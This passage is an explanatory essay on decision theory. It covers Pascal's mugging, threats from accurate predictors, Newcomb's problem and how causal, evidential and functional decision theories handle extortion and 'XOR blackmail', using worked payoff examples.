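# Threats from a Predictor: Can Complying Make a Difference, and What Follows for Pascal's Mugging?

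## What are a threat, a predictor and a Pascal-style mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A stranger who shows no sign of special power demands a small sum and threatens enormous harm if the target refuses. The target thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if she weighs each outcome by its probability, even a tiny chance of such enormous harm outweighs the money, so it seems she ought to pay.

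Suppose the stranger demands $5, threatens to kill more people than there are atoms in the universe, and adds that he already knows what she will do. He says he has studied her, or perhaps simulated her, and that his forecasts of this kind are nearly always right. This changes the problem, but it isn't obvious whether it strengthens or weakens the case for paying. Paying might prevent the deaths, or it might only be a sign that they were never coming, as a high barometer reading is a sign of fine weather but doesn't cause it. Her readiness to pay might also be the reason he approached her, since he would have had little reason to threaten someone he expected to refuse.

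### The three stages of a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two things that are both called threats. A country that announces it will fight if attacked is only reporting its incentives, because it would want to fight anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) was more interested in threats to do something the threatener would have no reason to do, such as ramming a car that will not give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages.

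A threat of this sort has three stages. The threatener decides whether to make it, the target complies or refuses, and the threatener decides whether to carry it out. Tobias Baumann's post *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a small example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. What they hold at the end depends on the choices they make along the way:

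| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays, Alice leaves the button alone | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob pays, Alice presses anyway | $10,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice can no longer get his $1,000, and pressing the button would only lose her $500. If Bob expects her to follow her interests at that moment, he can refuse without much worry. Schelling made the general point that a threatener wants the effect of the threat, and carrying it out adds nothing to that effect. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) described a similar game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener accepts or punishes. He also found that threats are usually somewhat implausible, because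 punishing leaves the threatener worse off or is irrational.

Ellsberg listed four ways for a threatener to get round this: he can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational (or actually be so). A threatener who expects to make more threats may also gain from punishing one refusal, because the next victim will hear of it. Baumann suspects that such signals hurt the threatener more often than they help him, since they also make other people less willing to deal with him, but he calls the matter far from clear.

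A *strategic threatener* threatens only targets whom he expects to comply, because carrying out a threat gains him nothing. He therefore has to judge how a target will respond before he makes a threat. A *committed threatener* makes threats and punishes refusal regardless of what he predicts the target will do. A *predictor* is an agent whose forecasts of how targets will respond are right far more often than chance. The letter r stands for the share of these forecasts that are right.

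### The original muggings

The term "Pascal's mugging" comes from a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which imagines a man who demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

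Yudkowsky's worry was about agents who take probability seriously and so cannot simply dismiss the mugger's story as too improbable. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. But 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so a mugger can raise the stakes enormously by naming a bigger number while barely lowering the story's probability. Yudkowsky grants that the magic powers need a longer description, which makes the story exponentially less likely, but this reduction is far too small to offset the stakes. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

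Schelling had remarked half a century earlier that a deterrent threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. In Yudkowsky's mugging, the threatened harm can grow faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no resolution. He worried about an artificial intelligence built to follow the formal rule, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

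Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. In his dialogue, a mugger tries to rob Pascal but has forgotten his gun. He instead proposes to take Pascal's wallet and return the next day with double its contents, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal sensibly replies that he would believe this larger promise much less, since he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

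To get past this, the mugger claims that he can deliver any finite amount of good by magic. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has such powers and will use them to keep his promise. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so he hands over the wallet. All the quantities in the bargain are finite, so he cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity, as critics of the original Pascal's Wager often do.

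The remedy may depend on whether the mugger threatens or promises. According to a 2010 post, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, committing in advance to ignore all blackmail solves Yudkowsky's case, in which the mugger makes a threat, but not Bostrom's, in which he promises a reward.

Neither mugger is a predictor. Yudkowsky's mugger claims that he can simulate people, but only as victims. He never says that he has simulated the person in front of him or that he knows how she will answer. Bostrom's mugger comes closer, because he has heard that Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility. But he keeps raising his offer until one works, which suggests that he didn't know the answer beforehand. Prediction is therefore an addition to the original problem, and an argument that depends on the mugger's foresight needs some reason to think that he has any.

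### When does it pay to comply?

Let c be the cost to the target of complying and H the size of the threatened harm, both in her own utility. If she complies, she loses c for certain and still runs whatever risk of the harm remains. If she refuses, she keeps c and runs the risk that comes with refusing. Comparing the two expected losses gives a rule. She should comply if

[P(harm if I refuse) − P(harm if I comply)] × H > c.

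For Bob, c is $1,000 and H is $10,000. If he is sure that paying would keep Alice from pressing the button, he should pay when he thinks the chance of her pressing it after a refusal is greater than one in ten.

Suppose the stranger who wants $5 threatens a harm as bad for the target as losing $10^20, which is far smaller than Yudkowsky's number. If she thinks refusing raises the probability of the harm by 10^-15, or one in a quadrillion, then complying is worth 10^-15 × $10^20 = $100,000 to her and costs $5. Under the rule, she can keep her money only if she thinks the increase is at most 5 × 10^-20.

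Whether the target should pay depends on how much paying changes the probability of the harm, not just on how likely the mugger is to be genuine. Suppose she gives him one chance in a million of having the power he claims, and thinks him exactly as likely to use it after payment as after refusal. The two probabilities in the brackets are then equal, so paying the $5 doesn't reduce the expected harm. But she would pay a mugger who had only one chance in a quadrillion of being genuine if he would certainly keep his word if he were. Paying can also make the harm more likely. If its probability is 3 × 10^-15 after refusal and 4 × 10^-15 after payment, complying costs her $5 and adds $100,000 of expected harm.

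Yudkowsky wrote that "tiny differentials" between tiny probabilities would determine the decisions of the kind of agent he feared, unless the probabilities cancelled exactly. One of the first readers to comment on *Pascal's Mugging* asked why they should not cancel, and why withholding the money would make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what is true of people may not hold for him. That objection weakens the evidence but does not remove it. With H at 10^20 dollars, the target can safely ignore the gap between the two probabilities only if they match to within 5 parts in 10^20, and a vague sense that the possibilities balance out cannot establish so close a match.

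The same difference appears in the study of deterrence between states. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) gives the deterrent value of a threat as proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. An adversary who expects the same punishment either way has no reason to behave better. A threatener therefore needs the target to believe both the threat and the promise to hold back if the target complies, but the muggings focus only on the threat.

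### Newcomb's problem and the word "if"

The rule contains two conditionals, "if I refuse" and "if I comply". Their meaning is clear when the threat comes from an ordinary robber, but philosophers disagree about what they mean when it comes from a predictor. The standard case for showing this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper.

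*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual payoffs for Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past forecasts were 99% correct put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take only that box. The predictor has left, and the contents can no longer change.

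People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. With r at 0.99, they average $990,000, while people who take both boxes average $11,000. On the other hand, the opaque box's contents are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz sharpens this second argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. The agent knows this without asking, which seems to give the agent a reason to take both. Schwarz reports that after more than fifty years of debate, no consensus is in sight.

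Three theories disagree about the case. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect, so she takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news if she learned she had performed it. She takes one box, because learning that she did would be strong evidence of a million dollars. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that gives the best results wherever that procedure is run or accurately predicted. She again takes one box, because an accurate prediction of her choice has to follow her reasoning to its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on any sum.

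EDT and FDT can recommend different acts when a correlation does not come from prediction. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On a simple reading of EDT, an agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that her craving already gives her this evidence, so smoking adds none. Under CDT or FDT she smokes, because her choice does not cause the lesion and the lesion is not a prediction of her choice.

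Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation she might observe, including being threatened. Besides asking what to do now that a stranger has demanded $5, a target who thinks in terms of policies asks which rule would serve her best across all the situations she might have been in, including some where no stranger turns up.

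Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to suppose something. Schwarz illustrates the two ways with the German nuclear programme. *If Germany had built nuclear weapons in 1944*, Hitler would probably have used them. Here we keep the past as it was, change one event and follow the consequences. A causal decision theorist reads "if I refuse" this way, so she holds fixed a forecast made yesterday. *If Germany did build them in 1944*, then something must have stopped Hitler from using them, because we know that he used none. Here we add a belief and adjust the others to fit. An evidential decision theorist reads "if I refuse" this way, so she asks what she could infer from her refusal about the harm, including what she could infer about yesterday's forecast.

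A functional decision theorist also asks what would happen, but she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and every accurate forecast of that output changing with it. This requires imagining that a fixed procedure gives an answer it doesn't actually give, which is a little like imagining a different answer to a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and they consider it the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Two targets with different decision theories can therefore agree about c, H and everything the stranger has done, and still put different probabilities into the same rule.

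## Can complying change what a predictor has already settled?

Evidential and causal decision theorists agree about most threats. They disagree only when the target's answer is evidence about the harm but does not help cause or prevent it. Whether this can happen depends on what determines the harm.

### What the harm depends on

In an ordinary threat, the harm depends on the refusal. Alice waits for Bob's answer and presses her button if he says no. Paying causes her not to press it and is also evidence that she won't, so Bob puts the same probabilities into the rule whichever theory he follows. This is true even if Alice has predicted his answer, as long as she threatens everyone and still waits to hear what they say.

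The harm can depend on a prediction instead. Suppose Alice predicted last night what Bob would say and pressed the button if she expected him to refuse. Bob receives the demand this morning, before seeing his bank balance. If he pays, he does not cause Alice to have left the button alone, but if she predicts well, his paying is strong evidence that she did.

The harm may also be independent of what the target does. Suppose a stranger tells her that a hurricane will destroy her house unless she pays him $1,000. He has no power over hurricanes, and hurricanes destroy the houses of people who pay such strangers no less often than the houses of people who don't.

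If everyone receives the demand, and H is much larger than c, the three theories give this advice:

| The harm depends on | Complying causes | Complying is evidence that | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal itself | the loss of c, and no harm | the harm will not come | comply | comply | comply |
| An accurate earlier prediction | only the loss of c | the harm never happened | refuse | comply | comply |
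| Nothing the target does | only the loss of c | nothing | refuse | refuse | refuse |

### A harm settled last night

Suppose the target owns a warehouse abroad worth $1,000,000. An arsonist has studied records of the past behaviour of everyone who owns such a warehouse. He doesn't simulate the owners, because that would raise a further problem. Last night he predicted whether each owner would pay him $1,000 today, and he burned the warehouses of those he expected to refuse. This morning he sends every owner the same letter, truthfully explaining what he did and asking for the $1,000. He predicts correctly for 99% of the owners who pay and 99% of those who refuse. The target can't find out whether her warehouse is standing until she has answered. She cares only about money, and nobody will threaten her again.

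| | Warehouse standing | Warehouse gone |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

An evidential decision theorist calculates her expected loss given each answer. If she pays, she loses $1,000 and has a 1% chance of having lost the warehouse, for an expected loss of 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. If she refuses, she has a 99% chance of having lost it, for an expected loss of $990,000, so she pays.

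In general, her expected loss is c + (1 − r)H if she pays and rH if she refuses, so she pays whenever (2r − 1)H is greater than c. With these stakes, r only has to exceed 0.5005, so she would pay even an arsonist whose predictions were barely better than chance.

This calculation works only if the arsonist is equally accurate about owners who pay and owners who refuse. A 99% overall success rate isn't enough. If 99 owners in 100 pay, an arsonist who knows nothing about them can be right 99% of the time by always predicting payment. He would burn no warehouses, so an owner's refusal would not be evidence of a fire.

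A causal decision theorist starts from the probability p that her warehouse has already burned. She can't affect p, so she uses the same p for both answers. Her expected loss is $1,000 + p × $1,000,000 if she pays and p × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever p is. She may well think the warehouse has burned, since she knows that she is going to refuse and that the arsonist probably foresaw it, but that doesn't give her a reason to pay.

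She does have to be very sure the harm is already settled. If she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the arsonist is lying about last night and will burn a standing warehouse if she refuses, refusing adds more than $1,000 to her expected loss. She then pays for the same reason she would pay an ordinary robber.

The case is Newcomb's problem with every payoff lowered by $1,001,000. Paying corresponds to taking only the opaque box, and refusing corresponds to taking both. An agent who cares only about money therefore can't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay here. Many people may feel more reluctant to pay an arsonist than to leave $1,000 in a box, but the case rules out the usual reasons for this, such as spite, justice or fear of encouraging him.

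### Why functional decision theory recommends paying

Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Newcomb's problem implies that an agent who follows FDT pays the arsonist, even though they write that such agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas". The arsonist made his prediction by working out what her decision procedure would answer. So when she imagines it answering "refuse", he has probably predicted refusal and burned the warehouse, and when she imagines it answering "pay", he has probably spared it. She compares the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the evidential decision theorist and reaches the same decision.

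She doesn't have to believe that her payment changes what happened last night. Refusing wouldn't spare her the letter either, because the arsonist writes to everyone. If he wrote only to people he expected to pay, she would have a reason to refuse that she lacks here.

How the arsonist makes his predictions also matters. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides. If the arsonist had predicted from eye colour, she would refuse him for the same reason. An evidential decision theorist who knew her own eye colour would also refuse, since she would learn nothing more about his prediction from her answer. A record of accurate predictions is therefore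 not enough for either of them. The predictions must also be accurate for people who share everything she knows about herself.

### The argument from dominance

One option *dominates* another if it turns out better whatever the facts are. Refusing dominates paying in the table above, however accurate the arsonist is. Even if he were right 999,999 times in a million, refusing would still save $1,000 in both columns.

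*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a further reason to take this argument seriously. People often can't do what would be best in light of all the facts, because they don't know which act that is. A rescuer who doesn't know which of two shafts the trapped miners are in should perhaps block neither, although blocking the right one would be better. But the target can't plead ignorance, because she already knows which act is better, like the player in Newcomb's problem whose friend has seen inside the opaque box.

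But dominance arguments can go wrong when they treat as fixed something that depends on the choice being made. The same textbook describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have more fun if she doesn't study. A man facing a robber could make the same mistake by reasoning that he will either be shot or survive, and that either way he would rather keep his wallet. If the student has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 20% chance when she doesn't, dividing the outcomes into "pass" and "fail" can't show that studying is pointless.

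So a dominance argument works only if the possibilities are independent of the acts. Causal decision theorists require causal independence, and the target's case meets that condition because nothing she does today affects last night's fire. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, which fails here because her warehouse is much more likely to have burned if she refuses. Each side accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

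Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, because each theory has its own version of it. If we hold fixed the link between the target's procedure and the prediction, instead of the prediction itself, paying does better. To them, the causal version is like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer while the sum stays the same. They are right that dominance depends on what we hold fixed. But a causal decision theorist can reply that the warehouse has either burned down or is still standing, and that the calculator analogy doesn't fit because she was never trying to control the result of a calculation.

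### Why aren't the refusers richer?

Suppose 1,000 owners pay the arsonist and 1,000 refuse. About 10 of the payers and 990 of the refusers have lost their warehouses. The average loss is $11,000 for payers and $990,000 for refusers. If refusing is rational, it seems odd that refusers end up so much worse off. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out the causal decision theorist's reply, which he credits to Gibbard and Harper. He first objects to stating the argument in terms of expected returns. An act's expected return is the same as its value according to EDT, so anyone who says that a rational agent maximises expected return has assumed that EDT is right. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation: payers do better than refusers, and the best explanation is that they choose better.

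Wells rejects this explanation using an imaginary game called Bluecomb, which has the same boxes as Newcomb's problem. Yesterday an observer put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the player had blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is richer but chooses worse, because he leaves $1,000 behind every time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about air travel. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. In the arsonist's case, nearly all the payers had a standing warehouse and gave up $1,000 for nothing, while the refusers chose the best option available in what was usually a bad situation.

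Blue differs from the target because he can look in a mirror. Once he knows his eye colour, taking one box gives him no further evidence about the money, and Wells agrees that under EDT he should then take both. The target cannot find out what the arsonist saw in her records, so to an evidential decision theorist her answer is still evidence about the warehouse. For Wells this difference doesn't matter, because whatever the arsonist saw was outside her control by this morning, whether or not she could see it too.

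Yudkowsky and Soares have another answer to the charge that predictors like this one reward irrationality. They grant that someone can invent a problem to favour any theory, even one that tells people to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who punished people for following CDT would be unfair to them. But the arsonist spares any owner he expects to pay, regardless of how the owner reasons, and every owner is able to pay. They call such problems fair, though they have not managed to define fairness precisely. In one difficult case, someone punishes everyone who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would. That agent always loses, although the punishment depends only on what people do.

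Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what a causal decision theorist would do before the arsonist makes his prediction, when a binding promise to pay would cause him to spare the warehouse. By her own estimate, the promise would cut her expected loss from $990,000 to $11,000, so it is worth up to $979,000 to her. The next morning, if she hasn't bound herself, she thinks paying $1,000 would be a waste. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that recommends its own replacement is a poor account of rationality. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency. Schwarz, criticising FDT, calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better. On this view, it was rational to become someone who pays before the prediction, even though paying afterwards is still irrational.

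*Cheating Death in Damascus* presses the objection to CDT further with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he is never wrong about this. She survives, which is worth $1,000 to her, if she is in the city he didn't predict. For $1 she can buy a coin to toss to choose her city, and even Death can't predict how it will land. The coin gives her an even chance of surviving, and without it she is certain to die. But under the versions of CDT that the paper considers, she treats Death's location as fixed while she compares her options. At least one of the cities then seems to offer her at least a 50% chance of surviving, worth $500 or more, whereas the coin is worth $499 after its price, so she declines it.

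Unequal opportunities can't easily explain this, since every traveller faces one safe city and one deadly one. The case suggests that holding a prediction fixed can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that the owner should pay the arsonist. Refusing is better than paying in both columns of the table, whereas each city is better than the coin only if Death is in the other one. A causal decision theorist could therefore revise her theory so that she buys the coin but still refuses to pay.

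### Finding out before answering

Suppose a neighbour offers to tell the target, before she answers, whether the warehouse is still standing, and that the arsonist predicts people's answers equally well when they have heard such news. For a causal decision theorist, it makes no difference whether she listens, since she will refuse either way.

An evidential decision theorist would pay the neighbour to keep quiet. Once she hears whether the warehouse is standing or has burned, she has no reason to pay the arsonist. She can foresee that she would then refuse, and people who refuse have usually lost their warehouses, so staying ignorant is worth up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to her. Wells does the same calculation for Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and finds that an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking into the box. In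 an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor exploits this by threatening to reveal the contents unless the player pays £100,000, which the player should do under EDT.

A follower of FDT has no need to pay to stay ignorant, but she may look just as odd, because she pays even when she can see that her warehouse is safe. Suppose the arsonist spared a warehouse if and only if he predicted that its owner would pay even after seeing it intact. She would hand over the $1,000, reasoning that if her decision procedure had output "refuse", her warehouse would probably have burned. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once she is safe. Many people think that she should pay when she gets there, although paying no longer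 benefits her. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, gratitude and promise-keeping probably explain part of that judgment, and the warehouse owner owes the arsonist neither.

### A letter that can only bring good news to people who pay

In the cases so far, EDT and FDT recommend paying because the harm depends on a prediction of the target's answer. A sender can also make paying evidence that the harm won't happen, even when nothing the target does affects it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes such a case, called evidential blackmail.

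An artificial agent trades shares. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal at one of the companies it has invested in, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known for her honesty has read the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and she predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She then sends the message only if exactly one of these statements is true:

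- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million. It doesn't reveal which statement is true.

Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, it loses $100 million and there can't be a scandal. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An agent that follows EDT would rather learn that it pays, so it pays. In terms of the rule, the probability of the harm is 1 given refusal and 0 given payment, and the $150 million harm is greater than the $100 million payment.

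But the researcher did not create the scandal and can't remove it, so paying affects only the agent's bank balance. In another version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail after the logician's "exclusive or", a house may have termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage, and the letter asks for $1,000. According to *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender makes no threat and says she did not put the termites there. She has arranged that, if someone would pay, she writes to them only when their house has no termites.

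The cost of paying is clearer if we include the cases where no message arrives. An agent whose policy is to pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses $100 million each time. The other 0.4% of the time, it receives no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. An agent whose policy is to refuse receives the message only when there is a scandal.

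| Policy | Expected payments | Expected loss from scandals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million | 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | $0 | 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal costs both agents the same amount, and the payer loses another $99.6 million on average for nothing. Yet if we compare only the agents that received a message, the payers look better off, because each lost $100 million while each refuser lost $150 million. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out nearly all the refusers, who received no message and lost nothing. The objection that refusers aren't richer therefore depends on which refusers are in the sample.

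### Two different reasons to refuse the letter

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking two people who have received the letter and have termites. Carl, who follows CDT, says he would still have received the letter, would still have termites and would be $1,000 poorer. His answer implies that the predictor made a mistake, although he knows she makes none. Fiona, who follows FDT, says the predictor would have foreseen her payment and not written to her, though she would still have had termites.

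*Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses Fiona's reasoning as a calculation. Let t be the probability of termites, which her decision procedure does not affect. In its calculation, the expected loss is $1,001,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) if she pays and $1,000,000 × t if she refuses, so paying is always $1,000 worse. This slightly overstates the cost of paying, because a perfect predictor never writes to a payer whose house has termites. If we count only the payments she would actually make, the difference is $1,000 × (1 − t), which still favours refusing unless termites are certain.

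Carl ignores the letter and refuses to pay the arsonist because, in both cases, the fact he cares about was settled before he chose. Fiona asks whether the fact she cares about depends on anyone's prediction of her choice. She pays the arsonist because the fire depends on such a prediction, and she ignores the letter because the termites don't.

An evidential decision theorist pays in both cases because she doesn't draw this distinction. The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The letter supports his complaint better than Newcomb's problem does. Taking one box doesn't by itself prove that someone is managing the news irrationally, since a follower of FDT also takes one box, and she doesn't choose acts for the news they bring. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein therefore leave open whether EDT's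 advice in Newcomb's problem comes from irrational news management.

Wells offers a game that catches an evidential decision theorist in a similar way and also gives every player the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player must take the box, either free or for $3,000. Since paying doesn't change what is inside, taking it free seems obviously right, and someone who does so gains $1,000 on average. But a predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and he controls a light:

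- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it free, he turns the light on.
- If the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns it off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.

Suppose for simplicity that he is always right, and that she sees the light on. If she pays, the box must hold the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes the box free, it has a one in three chance of holding the bill, and her expected gain is about $2,667, so under EDT she pays. If the light is off, paying means an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000. She therefore pays again, even though people who always pay lose $2,000 on average.

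The evidential decision theorist can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking at the light. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000. Every player has the same even chance of the cheque, so the evidential decision theorist can't say that others had better luck. Wells concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails against causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem but succeeds against evidential decision theory here.

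### Can evidential decision theorists avoid paying for the letter?

The best-known defence of EDT is the argument that, in the smoking lesion case, the craving to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable feeling it relies on, and associate it with Eells.

The tickle defence doesn't help with the letter. Smoking is evidence of the lesion only through the smoker's desires, which she can learn about before she acts. The link between paying and having no termites comes instead from the rule for sending letters. Even if the target knows her own mind perfectly and is nearly certain that she will pay, once she has the letter, refusing still means termites and paying still means none. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she also pays under a *ratification* procedure, in which an agent checks whether she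 still favours an act on the assumption that she has decided on it. They think she avoids paying only if she gives it a probability of exactly zero, because EDT can't evaluate an act to which she assigns no probability. As they point out, this helps her only after someone else has worked out that she should refuse and convinced her that she is certain to do so.

The tickle defence is also a problem for anyone who likes EDT because EDT recommends taking one box. If the target knows every fact about herself that the arsonist used, she learns nothing new about his prediction from her answer, so she refuses him. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence and ratification can both produce a version of EDT that recommends taking two boxes.

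A more promising defence is to choose a policy before any letter arrives. At that stage, the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whichever policy the trading agent adopts, so resolving to refuse is not evidence of one. The expected loss is $100.2 million under a policy of complying and $0.6 million under a policy of refusing, so EDT favours refusing. An agent that follows EDT and expects such messages would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself. Choosing a policy in advance also favours paying the arsonist, provided that the target chooses hers before he makes his prediction. A causal decision theorist who chose policies at that stage would agree on both points, since the policy would then cause the prediction.

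This works for an agent who thinks of it in time. An evidential decision theorist who has made no resolution, and first learns of the scheme when she opens the letter, still has reason to pay. To stop her from paying, we would have to tell her to act on the policy she would have chosen earlier, even though she never chose it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a theory, updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed to. It adds that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A homeowner may never have considered termites and honest predictors together, and it is then unclear which of her earlier states of mind should decide whether she pays.

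## Does refusing keep a predictor from threatening you?

The arsonist wrote to every owner, so nobody could avoid his letter by being the sort of person who refuses. A strategic threatener writes only to people he expects to pay. If he predicts well, he seldom threatens people who would refuse, which seems like a good reason to be one of them. But a target can only refuse after the threat has arrived, when refusing brings on the harm.

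### Two blackmailers who can't afford a refusal

Soares and Fallenstein call one such case counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent again trades shares, and a researcher can predict it perfectly from its source code. This time she has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. After its release the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. She doesn't want to lose $150 million herself, so she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. She then sends the agent a message proving that the virus is out and demanding the money.

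Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller version called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She too predicts perfectly, and she runs the program only if she foresees payment.

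Alice's threat to press her button had a credibility problem, because once Bob refused, pressing it would only lose her money. These blackmailers solve that problem in the first of Ellsberg's four ways, by binding themselves irrevocably. As a result, a mistaken threat ruins them too. The mechanical blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. The researcher would gain $100 million or lose $150 million, so he needs to be only 60% sure.

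Suppose the program is running and the letter has come. Paying costs the target $1,000 and stops the program, while refusing costs her $1,000,000. If she follows CDT, she treats the program's having been started as fixed, since nothing she does now can change that, and she pays because paying causes the smaller loss. If she follows EDT, she takes everything she knows as given, including the letter, and chooses the act that would be better news. She pays again, because paying still means the smaller loss. She pays under both theories because the harm now depends on whether she refuses, as it does with an ordinary robber.

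The blackmailer can go through the same reasoning beforehand. She concludes that both targets will pay, so she runs the program. Each loses $1,000 that a predictable refuser would have kept.

If the target made a binding promise to refuse before the blackmailer's prediction, it would cause her to leave the target alone, and it would also be good news. The promise is therefore worth up to $1,000 to a follower of either theory, and up to $100 million to the trading agent. But the blackmailer knows that a target who has made no such promise will pay when the letter arrives.

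### Reasoning with the letter in hand

A target who follows FDT has the same letter and makes a different comparison. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure, given such a letter, produced the answer "pay", and what would happen if it produced the answer "refuse". The blackmailer has already worked out that answer, so her behaviour differs between the two cases:

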